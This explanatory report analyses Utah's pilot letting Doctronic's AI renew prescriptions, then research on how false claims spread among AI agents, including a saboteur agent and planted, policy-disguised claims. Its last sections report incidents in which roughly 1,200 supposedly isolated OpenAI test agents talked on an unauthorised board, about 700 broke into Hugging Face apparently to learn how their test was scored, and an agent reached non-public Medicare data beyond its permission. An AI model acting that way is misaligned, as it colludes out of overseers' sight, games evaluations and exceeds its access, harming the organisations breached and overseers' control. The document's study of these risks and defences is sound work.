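Utah has gone further than the insurers by openly agreeing to let an AI system renew prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The system belongs to Doctronic, a start-up that runs a medical chatbot and a video-appointment service. Utah announced the pilot in January 2026. Seven months later, doctors were still approving every renewal, although there was a written plan for the system to start acting alone. Fortune (2026) was therefore premature when it reported at the time of the announcement that an AI now had clinical authority "without human oversight".

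### From a photo of a pill bottle to the pharmacy

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, lists the steps for renewing a prescription. A patient first proves their identity through an outside service, then photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches. If it can't, the request ends. Otherwise, it looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network for exchanging prescription records. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.

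The chatbot then asks how the patient takes the drug, what it is for, whether it works, and whether it has caused side effects. It also asks about allergies, other medicines, recent changes in health, and any blood tests the patient should have had. The software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It cannot prescribe a new drug or change a dose. Patients can ask for a human at any point and must see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic doctor if they have concerns.

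The agreement lists 192 drugs, including birth control and common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. It excludes controlled substances, drugs under special legal restrictions because people may misuse them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

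The last of these exclusions is less strict than its wording suggests. The list includes metformin, a diabetes drug, although the same memo cites it as an example of a drug for which kidney test results matter. The list also includes a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can be habit-forming.

A patient's usual doctor may not find out about a renewal. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the company leaves it to patients to tell their doctors, though it reports renewals to Surescripts.

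### When doctors stop checking first

The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every decision, after the fact |
| Three | Everyone after that | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

News reports describe a stricter first phase than the agreement does. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, and later renewals in that class are automatic. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients in total. Its drug list has nine classes, so 250 reviews in each would make 2,250.

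The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) states that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety, as well as reach 250 patients, before it moves to the next phase. The agreement lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but doesn't specify the results Doctronic must achieve to advance. *The Digital Apprentice* recommends returning AI agents to an earlier phase if their results get worse, but the agreement has no rule requiring this. The state can cancel the agreement at any time and for any reason, but someone has to notice a problem and decide to cancel.

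### What 500 urgent-care cases can show

In a study of 500 online urgent-care appointments, Doctronic's treatment plan matched the doctor's in 99.2% of cases, or all but four. This is the company's best-known figure, and both of its founders co-wrote the study. If the 500 cases were a fair sample of such appointments, the true rate of disagreement is probably between 0.2% and 2% (a 95% confidence interval).

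This is weak evidence of how often Doctronic would wrongly renew a prescription. Urgent care mostly deals with new, short-lived problems, whereas a renewal depends on how a long-term illness has changed. The doctor and the software could also agree because they made the same mistake.

The measure of agreement may also have been generous. Doctronic's first-choice diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of cases and differed in the other 95 or so. At most four of those could have had different treatment plans, so in at least 91 cases the diagnoses differed but the treatments matched. That can be reasonable, as when two kinds of viral infection are both treated with rest and fluids. It also suggests that many of these cases were not a hard test of choosing the right treatment.

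### What 250 clean reviews would show

Suppose doctors reviewed the first 250 renewals and found no errors. If the true error rate were 1.2%, there would be about a 5% chance of finding none, because 0.988²⁵⁰ is roughly 0.05. At 95% confidence, the reviews therefore couldn't rule out an error rate of up to about 1.2%, or 120 faulty renewals in every 10,000. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 reviews without an error.

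An overall count also provides very little information about the riskiest drugs. The list has five drugs that prevent blood clots. If they accounted for seven of the 250 reviews, finding no errors in those seven would be compatible with an error rate as high as 35%. Reviewing 250 renewals in each class would largely fix this, which is a good reason to prefer the version in the news reports.

All these figures assume that the reviewers resist automation bias and catch every error. Doctronic or the state could test this by planting a few unsuitable renewals.

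### The first five months of results

The state published early results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors considered the renewal appropriate.

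For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows:

- The AI recommends 720 renewals. The first doctor accepts about 655 of them and questions about 65.
- For about 22 of those 65, the second doctor doesn't consider the renewal appropriate either.
- The AI refers 280 requests to a doctor, who considers about 87 of the referrals overly cautious.

The 91% figure is more relevant than the 99.2% from urgent care because it comes from real renewals. But a doctor who asks for a blood test hasn't necessarily found a dangerous mistake. According to an earlier update of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, Doctronic had rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, and neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

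The 97% figure is weaker evidence because a second doctor reviewed renewals that the first had questioned, which could only raise the approval rate. To find errors that the first doctor missed, someone would also need to recheck a sample of the renewals that doctor had accepted.

Both doctors also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the doctors could all approve the renewal because none of them knew about it. Comparing their decisions therefore tests the AI's reasoning but not whether it had the facts it needed. The doctors worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review, which would be most useful if the reviewers could see patients' full medical records.

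Making the AI less cautious would also increase its autonomy, even within the same phase. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. If the AI approved every request that doctors thought it had referred unnecessarily, its renewal rate would rise from 72% to about 81%. But a looser setting would probably also approve some requests that did need a doctor. The state has said it welcomes caution in a new system and is in no hurry to reduce it.

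The pilot was still in phase one seven months after the launch, when Fierce Healthcare reported on it. The company had told the Associated Press in July that it expected to move to fully automatic renewals soon.

### Missed doses and missed warnings

Supporters of the pilot point to patients who run out of medicine because they can't see a doctor in time. In its memo, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites an estimate that 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. New patients can wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal and $39 for a video appointment. Its chatbot is available at night and in several languages.

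The memo also cites an estimate linking missed medication to about 125,000 US deaths a year. Doctronic could prevent only a fraction of these deaths. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, but that share includes people who can't afford their medicine, whom easier renewals may not help. Others forget or stop because of side effects. The state has no solid evidence yet that the pilot has reduced missed doses, because it planned to measure most of the benefits in later phases.

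The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of the pilot in a letter dated 20 April. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every renewal is a chance to adjust the dose and check for side effects or drug interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without such a review may spend years on outdated treatment. The American College of Physicians made a similar point in a letter to the board, adding that a renewal request can reveal a worsening illness. It was especially concerned about approvals with no doctor reviewing them at the time.

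John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, warned that using AI "without physician input" poses serious risks to patients and doctors, according to Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*. Doctors' groups worry that people with addictions could learn which answers get a drug approved, and that the AI could miss a subtle symptom. Excluding controlled substances reduces the first risk, although outside testers hired to attack the system found weaknesses. Doctors also have a professional interest in keeping the right to prescribe, but this doesn't make their medical objections wrong.

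The state refused to suspend the pilot, replying the next day that a doctor was already reviewing every renewal and that the board's role was advisory. The reply was reasonable for phase one, but the board was also objecting to what would happen once that review stopped. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The AI office's best argument is that in many practices, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of renewal requests and gives each one limited attention. If so, Doctronic might be replacing nominal review rather than careful review. The office acknowledged that there is little precise national data on this. It also noted that most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give emergency refills without a doctor's permission.

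These comparisons have limits, some of which the office pointed out. A pharmacist giving an emergency refill sees the patient face to face, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A chatbot can do neither, and past test results matter most for long-term illness. A speaker quoted by Drug Topics (2026) observed that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, but Doctronic can't. Letting pharmacists renew more prescriptions might therefore improve access with less risk, at least for people who live near a pharmacy.

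The pilot does not measure how often ordinary practices make mistakes with renewals, so an error rate of 1%, for example, could be better or worse than theirs. A fair comparison would give the same requests to Doctronic and to several practices, then ask independent doctors with full records to judge both sets of decisions.

### Changes the state proposed

In May 2026 the AI office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or hold a free video appointment before renewing any prescription. It decided against this because patients without a regular doctor, whom the pilot was meant to help, might lose access. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to choose one of these options and record why any declined.

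The office also argued that a stricter rule would add little safety, because the drug list already left out the medicines for which a full record matters most. But its other proposals suggest that the original list was riskier than the office had implied. It wanted to remove flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and to require recent blood tests for several drugs still on the list. Patients taking apixaban or rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots, would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. Outside criticism did lead the office to propose these specific safeguards while doctors were still reviewing every renewal.

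### How one mistake could reach many patients

A flaw in Doctronic's software could affect everyone who uses it, while a careless doctor can endanger only their own patients. If an update made the AI overlook an interaction between two common drugs, every patient taking both could receive the same unsafe renewal, a common-cause failure. In phase one, a doctor could catch each case. The monthly sample in phase three would probably reveal a frequent mistake but could easily miss a rare one. If a flaw affected one renewal in 1,000, a month with 2,000 renewals would contain two bad ones, and a 10% sample would miss both about 81% of the time.

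Errors could also carry over from one renewal to the next. Doctronic checks Surescripts before it renews a prescription and reports the renewal to Surescripts afterwards. If it wrongly renewed a drug that a doctor had told the patient to stop taking, the new entry could make the drug look current at the next check, and a doctor elsewhere might rely on the same entry. No such case is known, and the limit on renewals without an appointment should eventually stop the error from repeating. A note in the record that an AI system issued the renewal would help other doctors decide how much to rely on it.

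### The gap between state and federal law

US states license doctors and pharmacists, while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. An AI system that decides whether a patient should keep taking a drug could fall under state regulation, FDA regulation or both. Doctronic's executives consider their AI's work part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. They would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission, according to *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

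Utah could waive only its own rules, and did so through a regulatory sandbox that its legislature created in 2024. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office cannot grant a waiver alone and must work with the agency that regulates the industry. Here that agency was the professional licensing division, which agreed not to take action against Doctronic for renewing prescriptions without a medical licence, as long as the company follows the agreement. The division also relaxed some rules for online medical care, including the duty to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient.

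The agreement lasts 12 months from 24 October 2025 and can be extended once, by up to 12 months. Throughout that time, Doctronic must obey federal law and obtain any federal permits it needs.

Whether Utah's prescription-renewal AI is subject to FDA device regulation depends partly on doctors' role in the renewals. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software from device regulation. The exemption covers software that advises health professionals who can check the basis of its recommendations and don't rely mainly on it. The FDA interprets these conditions in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026.

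Doctronic would struggle to qualify in phases two and three, when no doctor reviews a renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. Even in phase one its case is doubtful, because the chatbot deals directly with patients. If the reviewing doctors approved renewals without scrutiny, they would also be relying mainly on the software, which could weaken a company's legal position as well as its safety checks.

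The FDA told Politico in January that the pilot was outside its remit, according to Becker's Hospital Review. By July it had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Lowell Schiller, a former chief counsel of the agency, said it might leave the matter to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation. Because the FDA's inaction does not amount to approval, Doctronic could still face federal action if the agency changed its position.

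### Who would pay for an injury

On paper, Doctronic bears most of the legal responsibility. The agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring and operating its system and preserves an injured patient's right to sue. Doctronic must also protect the two state offices from claims arising from its work. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a doctor.

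The company's own terms of service, however, stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, a patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200. A serious bleed could cost thousands of times more. In its May memo, the AI office proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals under the pilot.

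Courts might have refused to enforce such terms, but the terms could still discourage patients from suing. Insurance doesn't remove the problem, because an insurer generally pays only what its customer legally owes. TechTarget reported that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, considers the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. A patient might also struggle to prove what a reasonable AI system would have done, because courts have little experience judging such systems.

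The state agreed not to discipline a Doctronic doctor merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, provided the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. This protection makes sense in phase three, when the doctor may never have seen the case. It is less clear whether it also covers a doctor who carelessly approves a renewal in phase one. If it does, that doctor has less reason to review carefully, although the patient could still sue. The agreement gives pharmacists no similar protection, even though it relies on them as a safety check.

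### The FDA's two questions about risk

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper on devices that use AI models to generate text or other content. It proposes judging each function of a device on two scales, summarised in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). The first measures how independently the function acts, from providing information that doesn't direct anyone to act, through information that does, to supervised action and then fully autonomous action. The second measures how serious the consequences of relying on a wrong output would be, from limited to severe. Functions that score higher would need stronger evidence, whether or not they contain a language model.

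Prescribing medication is one of the paper's examples of fully autonomous action, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). Doctronic would fit that level in phase three, while phase one looks like supervised action. Phase two is harder to place but is probably closer to autonomous action. A doctor checks every renewal only after it has gone to the pharmacy, so the doctor can correct a mistake but not prevent it, and the patient may already have taken the first pill.

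Its place on the second scale depends on the drug. Wrongly renewing a vitamin or a hay-fever tablet would usually do little harm, but wrongly renewing flecainide or a blood thinner could kill someone. Wrong refusals matter too, because a patient who runs out of a blood thinner may have a stroke. Doctronic refers uncertain cases to a doctor, so the main danger there is delay. A single rating for the whole system would therefore mislead. If the FDA followed its own framework, it could accept modest evidence for hay-fever tablets and require much more for blood thinners.

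### Agents, shared models and testing after release

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) notes that the paper includes 26 questions, some of them about AI agents. Agents are hard to fit on a scale that rates one function at a time. An agent that looks up a record, questions a patient and sends a prescription performs several functions, and an error in the first can cause errors in the others. Rating each step separately could make a risky combination look safe.

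The FDA is considering "master files" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which many companies build their products. A model's developer could use a master file to give the agency information for reviewing devices built on the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) explains that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that device makers would still have to show that their own products were safe and effective. If many device makers relied on these files, the FDA could also see which products shared a model and might fail together, which hospitals currently have trouble finding out. The files would need regular updates because developers often change their models.

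RAPS reports that the FDA is considering an approach to premarket testing loosely based on how doctors qualify. This has some appeal for a system that can face an endless variety of questions. But an exam relies on the assumption that someone who answers a sample of questions well will handle similar cases well. That assumption is safer for doctors than for language models because the models are so sensitive to wording.

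The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. Utah's phases follow much the same idea. A trial of 250 reviews cannot detect rare errors, which gives some support for this approach. But monitoring has to track what happens to patients as well as how often doctors agree with the AI.

The FDA's paper is not binding. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the paper doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal authority to carry out the ideas it discusses. The agency invited comments until 19 October 2026. Until it adopts a firmer policy, companies like Doctronic have a good idea of the FDA's concerns but no new rules to follow.

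Meanwhile, ARPA-H, a federal agency that funds ambitious health research, is trying to build such systems. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare about its ADVOCATE programme, which aims to develop AI agents that help manage heart disease. Utah has signed a second agreement, with the company Legion Health, and Doctronic has held talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. If several states approved the same system, a flaw would reach more patients, but each state might see only its own complaints. A federal regulator would be better placed to notice the same unsafe renewal in all of them.

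## How errors and behaviour spread between AI agents

If Doctronic's software renewed the wrong drug, the mistake would reach other systems through shared prescription records. In a team of AI agents, a mistake can spread more directly, because each agent reads what the others write and builds on it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured this spread in *From Spark to Fire* by planting one false claim in a team and counting how many agents came to rely on it.

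### One false claim in a team of five

By Xie and colleagues' definition, an agent has adopted a claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim only to reject it doesn't count. For each agent i, their model tracks sᵢ(t), the probability that the agent holds the claim in round t of the conversation. The average of these probabilities is the share of the team that the claim has reached. Two constants control the spread:

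- β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading one colleague who holds it.
- δ is the chance that an agent holding the claim drops it in a given round, for example after checking a source.

The model updates each agent's probability with this rule:

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ) × sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β × sⱼ(t))]

The first part covers an agent that already holds the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that adopts it now. The product ∏ runs over every colleague j whose messages agent i reads, and gives the chance that none of them passes the claim on. If β is 0.37 and one colleague holds the claim, an agent has a 37% chance of adopting it in the next round. If four colleagues hold it, the chance is 1 − 0.63⁴, or 84%, even if all four copied it from the same place.

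The number of agents that hold the claim initially grows if β × ρ is greater than δ, where ρ (the spectral radius) measures how densely the agents are connected. When every agent reads all the others, ρ is the number of agents minus one. Dividing β × ρ by δ gives roughly the number of further adoptions that one adopter causes before dropping the claim. This is the R used earlier.

To estimate the constants, the researchers gave a random codeword to one agent in a team of five and ran the conversation for five rounds, 20 times for each pattern of connections. The results for three patterns were:

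| Who reads whom | β | δ | Share of the team reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| A central agent exchanges messages with each of the others | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Each agent reads only the one before it in a line | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

In the last pattern, each adopter would convert about 1.5 colleagues per round at the start (0.37 × 4), and adopters almost never reversed their choice. Agents have no reason to doubt a meaningless codeword, so these rates may be higher than those for a claim that looks wrong. The model's close fit is weak evidence because the researchers fitted two constants to only four points on each curve.

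An error can spread along a line of agents even when the threshold predicts no growth. In a one-way line ρ is zero, yet the codeword reached 92% of the team. The error can't multiply there, but it can still reach the last agent, which is a serious problem if that agent sends the payment. Xie and colleagues describe their threshold as a rule of thumb for early analysis, not a calibrated prediction of risk.

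### An outdated notice in six agent frameworks

The next test used LangChain, MetaGPT, LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and CAMEL, six frameworks (software kits) that developers use to build teams of agents. Each team had three or four agents with roles such as planner, coder and reviewer. The false claim was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. Every agent in every run adopted it in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% of agents did in LangChain. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop the spread.

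This test made it easy for the notice to spread, because the researchers wrote it into the first agent's standing instructions, which language models are trained to follow. When they sent a bare false claim as an ordinary message, it rarely reached the final result. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematics problems, where it did in 47% of runs. When they presented such a claim as company policy or an urgent security matter, it reached the final result in at least 77% of runs on five of the frameworks, and in 32% to 52% on CrewAI.

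An accidental error in a bank or hospital is probably somewhere between a bare claim and a disguised one. A loan agent that misreads an applicant's income passes the figure on as finished work from the team member responsible for it, though without invoking company policy. The next agent then has little reason to question the figure.

How far the false claim spread also depended on where it started. LangGraph and CrewAI teams both work through a coordinating agent. The claim reached the whole team when it started with the coordinator, but only 10% of the team in LangGraph and 16% in CrewAI when it started with an ordinary worker. A coordinator can therefore filter out a worker's mistake, but nothing filters the coordinator's own, so an organisation with a limited budget for checking should spend it on the coordinator first.

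### Blocking a false claim

Xie and colleagues also tested a remedy, a program that checks messages between agents. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of claims it has already confirmed. It passes on claims that agree with the record and returns those that contradict it for rewriting. The least strict setting lets uncertain claims through with a warning label, the middle one verifies uncertain claims from influential agents such as coordinators, and the strictest verifies all uncertain claims.

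The three settings kept the false claim out of the final result in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs. Having each agent review its own message before sending it kept the claim out in 32% of runs, most of them runs with the bare claim. When the claim was disguised, self-review kept it out in only 1% to 19% of runs, depending on the framework and the disguise.

The remedy took about 150 seconds to produce a usable, clean result at its lightest setting and 218 at its strictest, compared with 92 for self-review. That delay would be acceptable for a loan application but not for a card payment. Two other safeguards were faster and kept the claim out of more than three-quarters of runs, but they interrupted the work so often that only 11% and 16% of runs produced a usable, clean result.

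Detecting the claim was not enough. In a test that left detection on but removed the program's power to block or return messages, only 3% of runs stayed clean, compared with 2% with no defence. Knight Capital had a similar problem in 2012, when its system sent 97 warning emails but nothing stopped the router.

Even with blocking, the remedy mostly slowed the spread rather than ending it. In one LangGraph test, the setting with the lowest overhead cut β from 0.42 to 0.07 and the share of the team that the claim reached from 80% to 18%. But the fitted value of δ was zero, meaning that adopters never dropped the claim, so the model implies that it would keep spreading in a longer conversation. The remedy also needs a reliable source to check claims against. The researchers built a knowledge base for their tasks, which covered data analysis, mathematics and school science. Such a knowledge base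 can confirm the usual dose of a drug, but not whether a particular patient stopped taking it last week.

### Four arrangements of medical agents

*MedSentry* (Chen, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) tested how the pattern of connections between agents affects medical AI teams. Each team had five agents, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and received 5,000 harmful medical requests on subjects such as medication misuse and medical fraud. Doctors had helped to select the requests. In the attack runs, a saboteur replaced one of the agents, invented citations and evidence, and pretended that other professionals agreed with it. A separate AI system graded the answers from 0 to 90 against the American Medical Association's ethical principles.

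| Arrangement | How messages travel | Score without saboteur | Score with saboteur | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared pool | Everyone writes to and reads from one common record | 75.8 | 69.2 | 8.7% |
| Centralised | Agents report to a leader, who gives the verdict | 76.2 | 71.6 | 6.0% |
| Layered | Agents pass work along in stages, and the last one sums up | 78.3 | 75.8 | 3.2% |
| Decentralised | Agents exchange messages over a network with no leader | 81.8 | 79.7 | 2.6% |

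These scores cover roughly the first 75 words of each answer, so that length doesn't affect the comparison. For complete answers, the score fell by 9.6% in the shared pool and 2.7% in the decentralised team. The paper reports a 3.6% fall for the centralised team, which looks too low, because the underlying scores give a fall of about 5%.

Chen and colleagues attribute the decentralised team's advantage to redundancy and isolation. In a shared pool, an invented citation reaches all four honest agents at once, and their responses go back into the same pool. In a decentralised team, some agents can form an answer before the citation reaches them, which gives the others something to compare it with. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. The grader judged the whole discussion in both arrangements, so the saboteur's own messages may account for part of each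 fall, but they can't easily explain why one fall was more than three times the other.

Longer discussions gave the saboteur more influence in some teams. In the centralised team, the fall grew from 6% after one round to 17% after three, while in the decentralised team it stayed at 2% to 3%. Larger teams were more resistant. With the shared pool, the fall shrank from 13% with three agents to 9% with six, perhaps because one saboteur is a smaller share of a larger team.

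Another agent could undo most of the damage by giving the others a personality questionnaire, monitoring the suspicious ones and isolating any that behaved dangerously. This brought every arrangement back to within 3% of its original score. But because the method screens for malice, an agent that had merely misread a blood test would probably pass.

Xie and colleagues call a team "decentralised" when every agent reads every other agent's output, which is closer to the shared pool in *MedSentry*. The codeword reached 98% of agents in that team. Because the two studies use the word differently, their results conflict less than they appear to. In both, an error spread widely when many agents read it before anyone had checked it.

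*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 300 studies, mainly on medical imaging. It cites *MedSentry* when arguing that a team's resilience depends on how its agents are connected rather than on how accurate each one is. The *MedSentry* experiment supports only the claim that connections affect resilience. All its agents ran on the same model, so it could not compare that effect with the effect of accuracy.

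Clinical practice still appears far from these experiments. In their review, Zhu and colleagues found no fully autonomous clinical system, and they report that commercial products concentrate on writing notes and sorting patients by urgency. Few hospitals are therefore likely to be leaving treatment decisions to teams of agents yet.

### Why an agent accepts a colleague's mistake

Reid and colleagues suggest several reasons why an agent might accept another agent's mistake, and illustrate them with invented cases. In one, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10,500 units on a chart as 105,000. A person would probably ask whether someone had misplaced a decimal point, but the purchasing agent orders materials for 105,000 units. The factory-planning agent then receives both the forecast and news of the order, which look like two pieces of evidence but come from one mistake.

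Language models also tend to agree with whoever they are talking to. If one agent confidently states an error and a second agrees, a third faces more pressure to agree, even though no agent has checked the claim. Reid and colleagues expect this to happen more often when no agent is assigned to challenge the others.

The experiments suggest that appointing a reviewer to challenge other agents' work helps with some errors but not others. The reviewers in Xie and colleagues' teams did not reliably stop the outdated notice, probably because they could check only the other agents' work. But Zhu and colleagues cite a study by Ghafoor and colleagues in which structured peer review between agents reduced ethical violations by 89%. A reviewer can often recognise unethical advice from the text alone. A wrong kidney test result looks like a correct one, so the reviewer needs access to the original record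 to catch that kind of factual error.

Agents can also share an error without passing it on. In another invented case, a bank uses five fraud-detection agents built on the same language model, and all five miss a new type of fraud because they have the same blind spot. The bank takes their agreement as strong evidence that the payments are genuine. Common-cause failure like this can be hard to tell apart from contagion afterwards, because both leave records of five agents making the same mistake.

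### What the experiments leave out

None of these experiments involved a real patient, customer or payment. In a hospital, a pharmacist may question a dose, or a patient may say that the tablets look different from last month's. These checks add information that did not come from the agents. In the model's terms, they raise δ, which was close to zero in the codeword tests, so an error might die out sooner in a real hospital than in a team of agents working alone. The lawsuits against health insurers suggest, however, that such checks can become a formality.

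The researchers planted the errors, so their results can show what happens after a mistake but not how often agents make one. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is also much less capable than the strongest models of 2026. Those newer models may be better at noticing another agent's mistakes, but they may also present their own more convincingly.

The medical teams had at most six agents, but large organisations may eventually run hundreds. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (Venkatesh and Cui, 2026) studied groups of 8 to 512 agents working on coding, planning and question-answering tasks. It traced more than 1.5 million interactions and grouped them into cascades, each made up of all the work that grew out of a single starting claim.

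Most of these cascades were small and a few were very large. Their sizes approximately followed a power law with an exponent between 2 and 3, up to a limit. With exponents in that range, cascades above a given size are only about 10 to 100 times as common as cascades above ten times that size. The largest cascades became more common as the groups grew, but the agents' efforts to combine their results did not keep pace.

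Venkatesh and Cui measured activity rather than error, and a large cascade can be a sign of useful work on a hard problem. But if a large cascade started from a false claim, a great deal of work would depend on that claim. Tests on teams of three to six agents may therefore understate the worst case in a large organisation.

### 1,200 agents and the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

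METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main aim was apparently to learn how the test was scored rather than to steal the answers.

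This is evidence of behaviour spreading among AI agents, on a larger scale than in any of the experiments. The totals don't measure how much of it was contagion, because agents with similar training and tasks might have attacked the same target without any contact, just as trading agents can react separately to the same financial signal. The volume of messages makes contagion likely, but measuring it would require comparing agents that had read the board's posts about the attack with similar agents that had not. About 500 agents did not take part, so contact with the group did not always lead an agent to join in.

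Xie and colleagues and Chen and colleagues set up the connections between agents themselves, so they knew which agents could read which messages. The incident shows that this can't be assumed in practice. OpenAI's agents were meant to have no connections but ended up with something like a shared pool, the weakest of the four arrangements in the medical tests. A bank or hospital that wants to limit contagion therefore has to monitor which agents actually exchange messages, since a design document shows only the intended connections.

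The incident is much weaker evidence of how often AI agents in health care or finance would behave this way, because these agents were taking a test of hacking skills and their target was a software platform. OpenAI responded mainly by changing its own practices, although it also came under political scrutiny. Axios reported that the company had paused part of its model training for two weeks, and that US Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry in September.

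### An agent in Australia's Medicare portal

The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to review earlier incidents. The review found that an OpenAI agent working on a health research task in June had reached public and non-public data on a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026).

The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that an unreleased model opened non-public Medicare statistics on 18 June, during an evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, when it emailed a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the matter public later that month and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay.

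The known harm is limited. OpenAI said the agent had not accessed any personal health records or sensitive data, and KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* also describes the portal's contents as "non-sensitive". The government is still reviewing the breach, so for now the public relies largely on the account of the company responsible.

A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He apologised and said the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. Staff had treated the breach as a technical matter, he said, and had looked for technical contacts rather than ministers. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

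Kwon agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI, which had caused the problem, had not sent its email. The government may also have been slow to handle the news. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal "delays and worries in Canberra".

The Medicare breach was one of several. Information Age reports that OpenAI's agents accessed data on at least five Australian federal and state government websites, and that the company has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents took unintended actions. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing records for other cases. Anthropic told the committee that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government sites.

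In the Medicare case, an agent took the third route to greater autonomy by exceeding its permission in a system connected with health payments, but this did not set off a cascade. As far as is known, the agent read statistics and changed nothing, so it left no false record for a clinic or insurer to act on. The reports of the breach describe no interruption to payments or treatment, whereas Change Healthcare's customers lost a service they needed in order to be paid. The outcome could have been different if the agent had altered the records that clinics use to check whether a patient is covered. The attack on Hugging Face did not spread through patient care either.

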